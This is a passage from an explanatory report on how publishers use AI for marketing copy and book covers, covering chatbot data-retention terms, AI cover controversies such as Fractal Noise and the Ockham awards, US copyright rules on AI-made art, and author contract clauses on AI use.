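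Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that deleting a chat does not remove the user's data from models that have already been trained or from training runs already in progress. Claude would be unlikely to reproduce much of the novel if asked, because a single manuscript is a tiny part of the training data and appears only once. But the author could not withdraw the book, and many authors object to training on their work whether or not a model reproduces any of it.

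Enterprise accounts offer much more protection. OpenAI promises business customers that it does not train on their data by default, and it lets ChatGPT Enterprise customers control how long it keeps the data. Under Anthropic's Commercial Terms of June 2025, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, the company "may not train models on Customer Content".

If someone clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer from Claude, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, even if the account is commercial, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. A publicist who pasted in a novel and clicked thumbs-up on the resulting copy could easily send Anthropic the novel by accident. Text that Claude fetches from a connected service such as Google Drive is not included unless someone has also copied it into the conversation. The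 publisher's administrator can switch the buttons off. OpenAI may also train on conversations that users rate on personal ChatGPT accounts, even if those users have opted out of training.

Anthropic also keeps conversations longer, for up to two years, if its automated safety systems flag them as breaking its usage rules, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. A thriller with a detailed account of a bombing might be flagged, but a flag does not allow Anthropic to train on the book.

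Publishers that build their own tools can sometimes arrange for none of their text to be stored. OpenAI offers this to eligible customers who connect their software directly to its models. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a method OpenAI previewed in August for continuing this offer while checking for misuse across several requests. Since June, Anthropic has required 30 days' storage for its most capable models, even for customers who previously had none. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that staff cannot read the stored text by default, but a small group of reviewers may see it in cases such as a safety flag. Neither arrangement affects an editor using an ordinary chat window.

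Given the consumer terms, the HarperCollins lawyers' advice not to put whole manuscripts into open AI tools is sensible. Training would be a weaker reason to apply that advice to the publisher's licensed tools, but an AI company's promise not to train on a book does not give the publisher the right to upload it. The Authors Guild argues that uploading a work without permission may infringe the author's copyright, and some agents now negotiate clauses that forbid uploads.

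A HarperCollins employee told WIRED that the company had issued no general direction, according to Znews. The employee thought this was because the company knew that issuing one would cause an outcry. If there was no general direction, an editor who didn't think to ask the lawyers may not have heard their advice.

Staff who follow this advice will work from synopses and summaries, which is when a model is most likely to make up a quotation. Pasting in a few lines from the book, with the author's agreement, largely avoids both problems.

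### Products made for marketing

Some publishers use marketing products instead of, or as well as, a general chatbot. HarperCollins licensed Jasper, which is for marketing of any kind. Shimmr is for books, and *While streaming giants slash budgets and users flock from X* (Flatt, 2024) describes how it works. A publisher uploads the book as a PDF or e-book file. Several language models analyse its structure and "psychological values" to produce what the company calls its BookDNA. Other models then generate matching advertising text and pictures, and the system places the advertisements where it predicts readers with a similar psychological profile will see them. It keeps adjusting the combination of text, picture, channel and audience based on the results.

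Shimmr needs the whole book, so the questions about uploads apply to it too. Its founder, Nadim Sadek, told Flatt that books are "hermetically sealed away" from the training data of its models. A publisher would want that assurance in the contract, and the names of any other companies whose models process the file.

Publishers Weekly reports that Ingram Content Group, a large book distributor, has added AI tools for writing advertising copy and creating images to its advertising platform, Ingram iD, which the company says reaches four million active book buyers. Forbes reported in February 2026 that Penguin Random House was advertising for a senior engineer to develop its own AI systems for marketing and helping readers find books. Its parent company, Bertelsmann, had announced in January 2025 that it would give employees ChatGPT Enterprise.

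These products probably make the most commercial sense for older books. Sadek estimates that no more than 5 per cent of the 100 million or so titles published in English have ever been advertised. A publisher paying $23 an hour would lose money writing new advertisements for a novel that sells ten copies a month. At a dollar or two per draft it might not, and AI would then be doing work that nobody did before. For a new novel, however, a publicist or copywriter would otherwise have written the publicity.

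### Whether the copy sells books

Shimmr told Flatt that in its first six months, books on its platform sold 35 per cent more on average, and its advertisements earned twice Google's average benchmark for revenue per dollar spent. These self-reported figures don't show that AI writes better copy than people do. Most of the books had probably never been advertised before, so even an ordinary advertisement might have raised their sales. Publishers may also have picked books they already expected to do well. The result against Google's benchmark could be due as much to where the advertisements appeared as to their wording.

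A fair test would keep the book, price, cover and audience the same and change only the description. An online shop would randomly show each visitor either the publicist's version or the chatbot's, and compare how many people in each group bought the book. The publicist should work under normal conditions, including the usual amount of time, because the chatbot would replace copy written that way.

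Such a test needs many visitors. If 5 per cent of people who saw one description bought the book and 6 per cent of those who saw the other did, the shop would need about 8,000 visitors for each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A bestseller's page could attract that many quickly, but a typical first novel's might never do so. A publisher could pool results from many books, or count advertisement clicks, which are more common than sales. Clicks are a poorer measure, though, because an invented line of dialogue might attract plenty of them.

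## How AI-made artwork reaches a book cover and who owns it

A publisher may use an AI-made cover picture without anyone there knowing where it came from, because designers often buy pictures from a library or commission them from someone outside the company, whereas an employee who asks a chatbot for back-cover copy knows its source. The picture's origin also affects what the publisher owns, since the US Copyright Office does not recognise copyright in a picture that a machine made from a typed description alone.

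### From a description to a picture

Many of the best-known image generators are diffusion models. To train one, a developer collects a very large number of captioned pictures and adds random noise, which looks like television static. Some pictures get a little noise, and others get so much that they are almost invisible. A neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable settings, then estimates the added noise from each noisy picture and its caption. After each attempt, the training software adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error.

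Suppose a designer types "a lighthouse in a storm, oil painting" into the finished system. The software turns the words into numbers that represent their meaning and creates a rectangle of random noise. The network estimates the noise as if it covered a painting of a lighthouse, and the software removes some of that noise. They repeat these two steps, often a few dozen times. The early rounds settle the large shapes, such as where the tower stands, and the later ones add detail such as brushstrokes. Many systems make each estimate twice, once with the description and once without, and exaggerate the difference so that the picture follows the words more closely.

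An image generator builds a picture from random noise, so the same request produces a different picture when the noise is different. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment*, filed in January 2026, includes four pictures that the image generator Midjourney made from one request for a happy white bunny with low ears. The pose, lighting and floor are different in each. Several of the rabbits have high ears despite the request, and one is missing an ear. Midjourney warned in its instructions that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

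Those examples come from older software. According to the filing, models released since early 2025 can edit a picture from plain-English instructions, so a designer can now ask for a taller tower and keep most of the picture unchanged. Some newer systems also build pictures piece by piece, more like the way a language model writes.

A six-by-nine-inch front cover printed at 300 dots per inch needs a picture of 1,800 by 2,700 pixels, so the designer has to enlarge a smaller one. The picture also needs an area plain enough for the title.

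### Four routes to the cover

The publisher's own designer can type the description into an image generator. At least one employee then knows that AI was used, but the editor and author may not unless the designer tells them. The designer might also use a generator only for the rough concepts shown at the cover meeting, then hire an illustrator to draw the chosen concept. The printed cover would then contain no AI-made artwork, although the illustrator might have copied an AI-made composition.

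A freelancer or design studio can use an AI image generator and deliver a finished file. The publisher then depends on the supplier to disclose this, and a supplier who sees AI as an ordinary tool may not think to mention it.

Stock libraries sell licences to pictures that outside contributors upload. By January 2023, contributors had flooded many of these sites with AI-made work, according to Locus' *Tor AI Controversy* (2023). The novelist John Scalzi wrote at the time that designers commonly adapt stock pictures for covers, including the cover of his own most recent book. If the contributor has not labelled a picture as AI-made, or the designer misses the label, the publisher can print it without knowing that AI was used.

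AI-made artwork can also reach a cover through an editing tool. A designer whose photograph is too narrow for the jacket might use an AI feature in Photoshop to extend the sky, and think of this as retouching. The designer could then honestly say no if asked whether the cover contains AI-made artwork.

These routes can combine. A studio might buy a stock picture, extend it with AI and send it to a publisher that has a strict rule against AI art. The studio could not reliably vouch for the artwork unless it knew how the stock picture was made. Artwork for advertisements can arrive by the same routes, or an advertising platform can generate it automatically.

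The October 2026 reporting does not establish which of these routes HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster or Hachette used. Infobae mentions artwork in only one sentence, and the cover "design" it refers to could mean anything from a rough concept to the printed picture. The evidence on text is much better because it includes the agents' suspicious emails and the misquoted novel, while no published summary has a comparable detail about a picture. The reporting has too little detail to support any estimate of how many finished covers contain AI-made artwork.

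### *Fractal Noise* and *House of Earth and Blood*

Tor revealed the cover of Christopher Paolini's science fiction novel *Fractal Noise* in November 2022. Gizmodo reported that Twitter users thought the artwork looked wrong and traced it to a stock site, where a user named Ufuk Kaya had posted it. The site was Shutterstock and the picture was made with Midjourney, according to Publishers Weekly's *Tor Books Imprint Bramble Criticized for Use of AI-Generated Art* (2024).

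Tor responded on 15 December that it had licensed the picture from "a reputable stock house" without knowing that AI might have made it. An in-house designer had turned it into a cover, which Tor then showed to Paolini for approval. If Tor's account is right, nobody at Tor could have told him then that the picture might be AI-made.

Tor kept the cover, citing "production constraints". Paolini's book was not due until 16 May 2023, and Schaub reports in *Cover of Paolini Book May Contain AI-Created Image* that the novelist Xiran Jay Zhao argued five months was plenty of time to replace the cover. By the usual production schedule, though, Tor was already late. Paolini supported the decision and said that delaying publication would probably have pushed the book out of 2023.

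The Hindu reported that by February, people who objected to the cover were giving Paolini's unpublished novel one-star reviews on the book site Goodreads, while others posted five-star reviews to cancel them out. Tor had chosen the picture, but the ratings were for Paolini's book. Scalzi, another Tor author, said he would expect "100% human-derived" art on his own covers, including any stock elements.

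A similar dispute followed in May 2023 over the British paperback of Sarah J. Maas's fantasy novel *House of Earth and Blood*. The publisher, Bloomsbury, had credited the image library Adobe Stock for a picture of a wolf. The wolf matched an image by a contributor called Aperture Vintage that Adobe's site marked as AI-generated, according to The Bookseller's *Bloomsbury unaware image used to design Maas paperback was AI-generated*. Bloomsbury said it had not known this when it licensed the picture, and that its own team had designed the final cover.

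Locus' *Bloomsbury AI Controversy* (2023) noted that the wolf was "currently marked" as AI-generated, which doesn't establish whether the label was there when Bloomsbury's designer found the picture. If it was, the designer missed or ignored it. According to a Verge article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, people on social media criticised Maas as well as Bloomsbury, though it was unclear whether she was involved in the cover. The published accounts do not mention a replacement cover.

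A publisher could more plausibly claim in 2022 than now that it didn't know a cover image was AI-generated. In January 2024 Bramble, Tor's romance imprint, published *Gothikana* by RuNyx. A TikTok reviewer identified two Adobe Stock pictures on its cover, both with "Generative AI" in their titles. Bramble did not respond to Publishers Weekly. Tor had already been through the *Fractal Noise* dispute by then and had reason to check. Tor responded much more firmly in November 2026, when it withdrew the Ilona Andrews cover, than it had to Paolini's readers.

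### The Ockham awards

New Zealand's most prestigious book prizes, the Ockham awards, introduced a rule against AI-made covers for 2026. In November 2025 the organisers disqualified Stephanie Johnson's story collection *Obligate Carnivore* and Elizabeth Smither's novella collection *Angel Train* from a fiction prize worth NZ$65,000. A bookseller had suspected AI use, and the books' publisher, Quentin Wilson, confirmed it when the organisers asked, according to RNZ's *Top writers ruled out of NZ book awards due to AI covers*.

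An outside studio, Sugarcube, had designed the covers. The Spinoff's *How two AI book covers forced the publishing industry to reckon* (2025) reports that Wilson assumed the studio would use AI but did not tell either author. Sugarcube disclosed its use of AI on its website, which had a page about its "AI-assisted book cover design" for Wilson's company. Johnson had suggested a wicked-looking cat with fake teeth but received one with human teeth. She said that if she had known about the AI, she would have asked the designers not to use it.

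Wilson later told the organisers that he had not fully understood, when he entered the books, that AI had created the covers, according to the New Zealand Book Awards Trust's *Book Awards Trust relaxes ruling on AI covers for 2026 awards* (2025). This differs slightly from his account to The Spinoff, which was that he was happy for designers to use AI once they had original concepts for it to work with. The two accounts are compatible if he expected AI to play only a small part. A publisher can know that a studio uses AI without knowing how much of a particular picture came from it.

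Wilson also objected to the timing, because the rule appeared in the entry pack on 7 August, months after designers would have finished the covers. On 5 December the trust readmitted both books, saying that two fine authors had suffered for their publisher's mistake. It also invited three other publishers to resubmit. They had read the rule and told the administrator that their covers had originated with AI, so for a while they were worse off than if they had said nothing.

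Neither book appears on the fiction longlist in Books+Publishing's *Ockham 2026 longlists announced*. That may have had nothing to do with the covers, since the awards had more than 170 entries. Johnson also worried that people who learned about the cover would wonder whether AI had written the stories too.

### Human authorship

U.S. copyright law protects "original works of authorship", and every court that has considered whether an author must be human has ruled that they must. The main case about AI is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied in 2018 to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and named his AI system as its author. The Copyright Office refused. A federal court upheld the refusal in 2023, as did the appeals court in Washington, D.C., in 2025.

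The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, without comment, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. This left the appeals court's ruling in place without endorsing it, though some coverage said the Supreme Court had affirmed the rule. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* points out that Thaler wanted the machine recognised as the author, so his case did not decide how much a person has to contribute when using AI as a tool, which is the question for nearly any book cover.

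The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) concludes that copyright covers what a human author expressed in a work, even if the work also contains AI-made material. Copyright does not cover material where people had too little control over the result. The Office found that prompts alone do not give enough control with the technology then generally available. Whether a person contributed enough beyond the prompt depends on the individual case.

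A designer can contribute more by giving the generator a drawing to work from. If that drawing is still visible in the result, copyright protects the designer's own expression but not the parts the AI added, according to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025). Painting over the output or creatively arranging several pieces of it can also count as human authorship.

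Another artist is now challenging the Office's view of prompts. Jason Allen entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times in 2022, chose one result, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. The picture won a state art competition. The Office was willing to register Allen's own changes if he excluded the Midjourney picture underneath, but he refused and sued.

Allen argues that luck has always played a part in art and that photographers own pictures containing things they did not plan. The U.S. Copyright Office replies that photographers can claim the choices they made, such as the pose, costume and light. It says Allen is no more the artist than a collector who commissions a painting and rejects several attempts before accepting one. The Office treats his 624 attempts as evidence that he had little control over the outcome.

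That argument is persuasive for software that produces a new picture each time. It is weaker for current tools, which let a designer change one element at a time and keep the rest, and the Office says in the same filing that the case does not concern those tools. But publishers cannot count on this difference to matter. In earlier guidance on AI-made text, the Office took the view that follow-up instructions may increase a person's influence, but that the system still determines how they are carried out.

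The case was still undecided on 25 November 2026, when *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) reported that both sides had asked for judgment without a trial. The federal court in Colorado hearing the case does not have to follow the Washington appeals court.

### The duty to disclose

Copyright exists from the moment someone creates a work, but an American publisher normally has to register the work before suing over it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) requires applicants to disclose AI-made content, briefly explain what people contributed, and exclude any AI-made part that is more than trivial from the claim. For the lighthouse, the applicant could write "background picture generated by artificial intelligence" as the exclusion. The same analysis applies to edits made with Photoshop's AI features.

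Disclosing AI use does not usually prevent copyright registration. The Copyright Office said in January 2026 that it had registered thousands of works created using AI. In 2025 it registered an AI-generated picture by the creator of the image tool Invoke because the picture contained enough human authorship, according to PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted*.

If an applicant conceals AI use, the Copyright Office may cancel the registration for leaving out essential information. A court may also disregard the registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information that would have led the Office to refuse it. Deliberate blindness to the facts counts as knowledge. A publisher deceived by a freelancer would therefore avoid the second penalty, but it still would not own a copyright in the AI-made picture.

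The publisher owes this duty to the Copyright Office. The duty does not require the publisher to tell the author anything. If there is a registration, an author could look it up and read what the publisher excluded.

### One cover, part by part

Suppose the lighthouse picture goes on the front cover of a novel. The designer typed one prompt, picked the best of four results and did not edit it. The designer then drew the title by hand with its last letter as a breaking wave, set the author's name in an ordinary typeface and arranged everything on the cover.

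| Part | Does US copyright cover it? | What a rival publisher could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made lighthouse | No | Copy it exactly |
| Wording of the title and the author's name | No | Reuse the title, subject to other laws |
| Ordinary typeface | No | Use the same one |
| Drawn wave in the title | Yes, if it is creative enough | Draw a different one |
| Layout as a whole | Only the particular arrangement, if it is creative enough | Use the same general style, but not copy that arrangement |
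| Text of the novel | Yes | Nothing without permission, apart from fair use |

Federal rules exclude titles, names and mere variations in lettering from copyright, so the designer's neatly hand-drawn capitals would probably not qualify. The wave has a better chance because it is a picture. A layout with the title centred above a lighthouse is so common that the publisher might have no claim to it.

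A rival could scan the jacket, remove the lettering and print the same lighthouse on its own thriller, and the first publisher would have no copyright claim over the picture. If the rival copied the whole jacket, the publisher could sue over the wave and perhaps the arrangement. It might also have a claim under trademark or unfair competition law if readers were likely to confuse the two books. If an illustrator had painted the lighthouse and transferred the copyright to the publisher, the publisher could sue over the copying of the painting alone.

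An AI company's terms of use would not help much, because the company can give a customer whatever rights it has in a picture but cannot transfer a copyright that does not exist. Using the picture could also be risky even though it has no copyright. If the lighthouse closely resembled an existing painting, the painter might sue the publisher.

The loss may be small in practice. Many stock licences are non-exclusive, so publishers already accept that a licensed picture may appear on someone else's book. Rivals also cannot easily tell which parts of a jacket are AI-generated, and copying the wrong part would be expensive. Publishers therefore have a commercial reason not to disclose an AI-made background, since competitors would then know what they can copy.

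An unprotected picture on the cover does not affect the novel's own copyright, because the author wrote the text. Linklaters' *Copyrightability of AI-Generated Materials and US Copyright Law* explains that even when AI-made material is inside a larger human-written work, only that material lacks protection. The Copyright Office applied this in 2023 to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel with Midjourney pictures. The author kept the copyright in the words and in the arrangement of words and pictures, but not in the individual pictures.

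The same applies to back-cover copy. If a chatbot wrote it from a prompt, a competitor could reuse the wording, except for anything creative an employee added and any lines quoted from the novel.

Other countries may apply a different standard. According to The Decoder, a Munich court recently refused copyright protection for some AI-generated pictures because they were too generic and nobody had reworked them, but it accepted that substantial human input could change the result.

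### What illustrators stand to lose

An illustrator loses a commission when a publisher uses a generator instead. The loss is less direct on covers such as *Fractal Noise*. Tor had already decided to use a stock picture, so it was probably another contributor to the stock library who lost a licence fee. Scalzi said in 2022 that stock libraries were selling AI art and undercutting human creators.

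Kala Elizabeth, a freelance illustrator, thought Bloomsbury should not have used stock images for Maas's book, because a publisher of that size could afford to hire an illustrator. Her complaint is as much about budgets as about AI, since a publisher that banned AI-made pictures could still save money by licensing a photograph of a wolf instead of hiring one.

The cover disputes are poor evidence of how much work illustrators have lost. They involve a handful of books, which people noticed because something about the picture or its credit revealed the use of AI. Measuring the loss would require comparing commissions and fees from before and after generators became common, and separating the effect of AI from that of smaller budgets and ordinary stock pictures. An illustrator whose emails go unanswered usually cannot tell which of these is the reason.

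Publishers' stated positions on AI vary. Penguin Random House told Hindustan Times that AI can support some of its work but does not replace illustrators. The cover designer Todd Atticus told The Spinoff about a large British publisher that had banned AI at every stage of production. He said it is easy to hate AI when it threatens your job, and "even easier if the job the AI does is just bad". If illustrators are protected only because AI does the job badly, they will become less secure as image generators improve.

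## What authors must be told and what they can refuse

If a contract doesn't mention AI, the publisher can usually put an AI-made picture on the cover, or have a chatbot write the copy, without telling the author. Authors have a stronger claim over the manuscript because they normally own its copyright. Writers' organisations and agents have drafted clauses that give authors more control, but some of these clauses allow more AI use than an author might expect.

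### When the contract does not mention AI

Under the usual terms, the publisher chooses the jacket, writes the description and runs the promotion, and the author has at most a right to be consulted. These terms don't depend on how the publisher does the work, so a publisher that can give the back-cover copy to a freelance writer without asking the author can, on an ordinary reading, also give it to a chatbot. Even a right of approval helps only a little, because an author can approve an AI-made cover without knowing AI made it, as Christopher Paolini seems to have done with *Fractal Noise*.

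It is less clear whether a publisher's employee may upload the manuscript to a chatbot. The author licenses the publisher to copy the novel for certain purposes, and uploading it makes another copy. A publisher could argue that the licence covers this, just as it covers emailing the file to a freelance publicist. The author could reply that nobody negotiating a book deal meant to license copies to an AI company. The answer may depend on the contract's wording and on which chatbot account the employee used.

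Hindustan Times reported that an executive at one of the Big Five publishers said they had decided against adding specific AI wording to contracts because the field is changing quickly and norms differ between imprints and editors. The article is mainly about authors' use of AI, but a contract that doesn't mention AI also leaves the publisher free to use it.

According to Foster in *Publishing's Thoughts on AI*, Penguin Random House, Hachette and Macmillan have added clauses promising not to allow AI training on a book without the author's consent, though authors or agents often have to negotiate for them. Such a clause would not stop a publicist from using a chatbot to write a press release.

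### AI clauses

The Authors Guild's *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses* offers clauses for authors and agents to choose from. Under its basic clause, the publisher has no right to use the book for training AI or in AI output unless the contract expressly grants one. However, the publisher may use the book with "internal AI-powered tools and technologies" in its normal operations, including to improve marketing and advertising, without asking the author. The Guild tells authors that they "will likely have to allow this" and should make sure the exception has clear limits.

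The Authors Guild calls this a "narrow carveout" in its press release, but it could cover much of what WIRED reported. It would probably apply to an employee who put a novel into the company's licensed Claude account and asked for back-cover copy. An author could argue that Claude is not "internal" because it is Anthropic's tool, so the contract would ideally define the word.

A separate Guild clause bars the publisher from uploading the book to consumer AI systems for summaries, assessments or marketing copy without the author's written permission. It also covers the author's personal information, so a publicist could not paste the author's questionnaire into a personal ChatGPT account.

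The first version of this clause, which the Authors Guild (2026) published on 16 April, was stricter. The publisher would have promised that it would not edit with AI, apart from basic spelling and grammar checks, and that any changes it proposed to text or art "will not have been created by AI". Six days later the Guild removed the promise about proposed changes and limited the editing ban to substantial edits. It did not explain why, but a publisher might have found it hard to make the original promise on behalf of every freelance editor and designer.

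The Authors Guild (2023) introduced a consent clause for covers in June 2023. In the current version, the publisher agrees not to use AI-generated pictures on the cover or inside the book without the author's express approval. A designer may still use AI as a tool if the designer controls the final artwork and it "substantially comprises human creation". For example, a designer could probably use AI to extend the sky in a photograph, but could not generate a whole lighthouse from a prompt.

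None of the Guild's clauses requires a person to write the back-cover copy. The British science writer Clegg (2025), in *AI and book contracts*, reports seeing a contract term that does, in which the publisher promises that the cover, any illustrations and the cover copy will be "primarily the creative work of a human". The word "primarily" allows a chatbot's suggestions, and perhaps a chatbot's draft that an editor rewrites.

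The broadest wording comes from the Society of Authors, the British writers' union. Its 2023 guidance advised authors to ask publishers to confirm that they "will not make substantial use of AI for any purpose" connected with the book without the author's consent, according to The Bookseller's *SoA urges vigilance in new AI guidance for authors*. The guidance also suggested forbidding AI cover design outright.

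Some agents have their own clauses forbidding publishers to run an author's material through a language model, according to Infobae. The published reports don't give the wording. If the ban is as broad as it sounds, it would cover a company's licensed tools as well as personal accounts.

| Clause | What it would forbid | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Guild: no uploads to consumer AI | Pasting a novel into a personal ChatGPT account | Using the company's own AI tools; writing copy from a plot summary |
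| Agents: no language models | Uploading the manuscript to any chatbot | AI-made covers; possibly copy written from a staff member's summary |
| Guild: consent for AI artwork | Covers such as *Fractal Noise* and *Obligate Carnivore*, unless the author agreed | AI as a designer's tool; AI pictures in advertisements |
| Contract term reported by Clegg: human cover copy | Back-cover copy written mostly by a chatbot | AI-written press releases and pitches |
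| Society of Authors: no substantial use | Most of the reported uses, including publicity, without consent | Minor uses |

The artwork clause would have applied to *Fractal Noise* even though Tor said it didn't know where the picture came from, because the clause makes no exception for ignorance. A publisher that signed the clause would therefore have good reason to get the same promise from its design studios and stock libraries.

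No AI clause would have helped the agents who received suspicious rejection letters, because a publisher has no contract with an author it turns down. Such a clause would also struggle to prevent invented quotations like those in one novelist's marketing copy. A ban on uploading the manuscript might make them more likely, because staff would then work from summaries. The novelist needed a different term, requiring the publisher to send out copy containing quotations for checking before release and to correct shop pages within a few days of a complaint.

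### Enforcing an AI clause

An AI clause can be useful even when it fails to keep AI out of a book's artwork. Both contracts for the Ilona Andrews cover banned generative AI, and it was used anyway, but Tor withdrew the cover. Four years earlier, Tor had kept the cover of *Fractal Noise*, for which no contractual ban is known. Readers' attitudes and other things had changed in between, but a signed promise must have made the Andrews cover harder to defend.

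A clause on AI use is easiest to enforce before the book is printed. When a cover concept or draft copy arrives, the author or agent can email the publisher to ask whether anyone used AI to make any part of it, including stock pictures. If so, the author can object while replacing the cover takes only a designer's time. If the publisher says no and that turns out to be false, the author has the denial in writing.

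After publication, the author could sue for breach of contract but would have to show a loss, and proving how many copies a novel would have sold with a different cover is very hard. Few authors would want to sue their own publisher, and the bestselling authors who spoke to WIRED were afraid even to be named. A clause is more useful if it specifies the remedy, such as a replacement cover at the publisher's expense.

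It is harder to prove that an employee uploaded a manuscript to a chatbot than that a cover was made with AI, because the evidence is in the employee's chat history. An author who did find proof might also have a copyright claim. But under US law, an author generally can't recover fixed "statutory" damages or legal fees if someone infringed an unpublished work before it was registered, and few novelists register a manuscript before publication. The author would then have to prove an actual loss or the publisher's profit from the copying, and either might be close to nothing. It would often be more useful than suing to ask the publisher which account the employee used, and to have the file deleted and training turned off.

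An author who has already signed a contract can ask for an amendment, and the Guild offers its clauses for that purpose too. The imaginary novelist who sold a book in April 2026 should ask before January 2027, when the back-cover copy is due. The publisher can refuse, but it will want the author's help with promotion later that year.

### What authors must promise

In the same contract, authors usually give a warranty (a promise that a statement is true) that the book is original. This requirement is older than chatbots, but according to The Week's *When bots write books*, publishers increasingly interpret "original" as ruling out AI-made text and images.

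Some publishers are more explicit. Kommersant's *Издательства отписываются от ИИ*, summarising a Financial Times report, says that Pan Macmillan requires confirmation that a person created the work and Bloomsbury bans generative AI. In 2023, Bloomsbury unknowingly printed an AI-made wolf on a Sarah J. Maas paperback. Microcosm, a small American press, doesn't let authors use a chatbot even to check spelling and grammar.

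The Guild's model clause requires the author to disclose any AI-generated text and to include only a minimal amount. The Guild offers 5 per cent as a possible limit, which would be 4,500 words of a 90,000-word novel. An author would have to disclose even one AI-written paragraph, while a publisher could use a chatbot to write all 200 words of the back-cover copy without disclosing it.

There are good reasons for the author's duty to be stricter than the publisher's, but they don't justify the publisher having no duty at all. The publisher is paying for exclusive rights in the novel, and AI-written passages may have no copyright to sell. In Mondaq's *AI, Authorship, And Risk Management*, British lawyers warn that doubts about originality could leave a publisher with a manuscript it can't exploit commercially. Readers also buy a novel for the author's writing, and few buy it for the back-cover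 copy.

### *Shy Girl* and *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*

Two withdrawn novels show how severe the consequences can be for an author. Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* before Hachette acquired the rights. It was already on sale in Britain when readers began to suspect that AI had written much of it. In March 2026 Hachette cancelled the American edition and stopped publishing the British one, according to CzechCrunch's *Hon na čarodějnice v knižním světě*.

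Ballard denies writing the book with AI. She says an acquaintance who edited the earlier, self-published version used it, and she plans to take legal action. If she is right, she may still have unknowingly broken a promise that the text was original. A publisher that unknowingly uses an AI-made stock picture on a cover is in much the same position, though it doesn't risk losing a book deal.

Jerry Falade's crime novel *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* was still far from publication when its deal collapsed. Fourteen publishers had bid for it, and Minotaur, a Macmillan imprint, won with an offer reportedly worth more than $2 million. An editor then pointed out possible signs of AI use. In late July 2026 Falade's agents at Europa Content withdrew the book by email, which ended the deal. Some summaries wrongly say Macmillan cancelled the contract.

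Schmidt, Michel and Brammer report in *An author’s $2 million book deal was pulled over suspected AI use* that the agents told publishers they were "no longer able to authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved". The agents did not say that AI had written the novel. They had earlier accepted Falade's assurance that he had not used AI as a resource in the writing or editing. They gave up a commission of about $300,000, which suggests their doubts were serious but doesn't show they were right.

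Falade denies the accusation and says he used AI only for research. He has posted messages about the book from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They are evidence that he had started the novel by then, but they don't show how he finished it. He also believes the accusations were racially motivated. He said three Black authors had lost major deals or had them disrupted in 2026 over suspected AI use, while popular white writers who admit using it are "still doing fine".

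Publishers do not always respond in the same way. Simon & Schuster has stood by H.M. Wolfe, who denies similar allegations about her novel *Daggermouth*. No published finding establishes who or what wrote any of these books. Falade lost his deal because his agents could not verify how he had written his book, while the three publishers in the WIRED report have not had to show how they wrote the copy for their books.

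### What authors have asked for

In the open letter of June 2025, authors asked publishers for promises outside individual contracts. They wanted publishers not to release machine-made books or replace staff with AI, to hire only human audiobook narrators, and to reject books written with AI tools trained on copyrighted work without consent or payment. The novelist Rioghnach Robinson, one of the organisers, welcomed the contract clauses that keep books out of AI training but feared that publishers would start generating competing titles themselves, according to Michigan Public.

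NPR asked all five publishers to respond, but only Simon & Schuster did so before the deadline. Its spokesperson said the company "takes these concerns seriously" and was protecting its authors' intellectual property. The statement did not address the request about replacing staff, the one most closely related to the later reports of chatbots writing publicity.

The Authors Guild's position is more moderate than the letter's. In its annual report for 2025, the Authors Guild (2026) said it "does not oppose the use of AI per se", though it wants labels on AI-generated content so that readers know what they are buying. Its April statement called on publishers to get an author's written permission before anyone uploads a work to "any AI". That is hard to reconcile with its model contract, which lets publishers use the book with internal AI tools without asking. The Guild may want publishers to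 ask permission for every use but expect them to agree only to the contract's terms.

The Society of Authors' *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (2026), which writers' organisations launched in October, went further. Under it, a publisher would post its AI policy on its website, get permission before using an author's work in a generative AI system, and be open about AI content that forms a material part of anything it presents "to creators or their audiences". The last commitment would probably cover back-cover copy, and perhaps rejection letters. The early signatories included one small British publisher, Alma Books, and none of the Big Five.

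Ganley (2026), the Society's chief executive, defended the charter in *CEO Blog* as a way to get publishers to say publicly whether, how and where they use AI, because she worried that people were using it "in the shadows". The Society's withdrawal weakened a charter that would have given authors more information.

South Korean publishers and writers have agreed on something similar. In September 2026, twelve organisations announced voluntary principles that advise publishers to settle the scope of AI use with the author. The principles may take a while to put into practice. In a survey of 188 Korean publishers that July, 66 per cent agreed that contracts needed terms on AI notices and disputes but had not prepared any, according to Segye Ilbo's *출판계 AI 사용원칙 마련…“AI는 도구, 창작 주체는 사람”*.

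### Operational and creative uses

Hachette supports operational uses of AI but not creative ones. In theory, authors could use this distinction to know what to expect, but it works better for some items than others.

Using software to choose who sees an advertisement is the easiest case. For example, it might show an advertisement for a thriller to people who bought three similar books. Readers don't see the target list, and it isn't creative work. But even this operational use can require the author's permission, because some advertising systems need the whole book to find its likely readers.

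A press release that gives the publication date, price and tour stops is little more than a form, but explaining why a novel is moving takes some skill. A journalist may decide whether to read the book based on that explanation.

Back-cover copy is both a sales tool and a piece of writing. An author could reasonably read Hachette's statement as a promise that a person writes the copy, and an employee could just as reasonably read it as permission to use a chatbot.

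A cover image is creative in any ordinary sense, but it also helps sell the book. If helping to sell a book were enough to make a use of AI operational, using AI for the cover would be operational too.

The distinction fails because "operational" describes the work's purpose and "creative" describes its kind, so one item can be both. It would be easier to ask whether the public will see the result in the book or its promotion, and whether anyone gave the author's text to an AI system. Only the second question would apply to the target list, while the first would always apply to the other three items.

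### Whether publishers should tell authors

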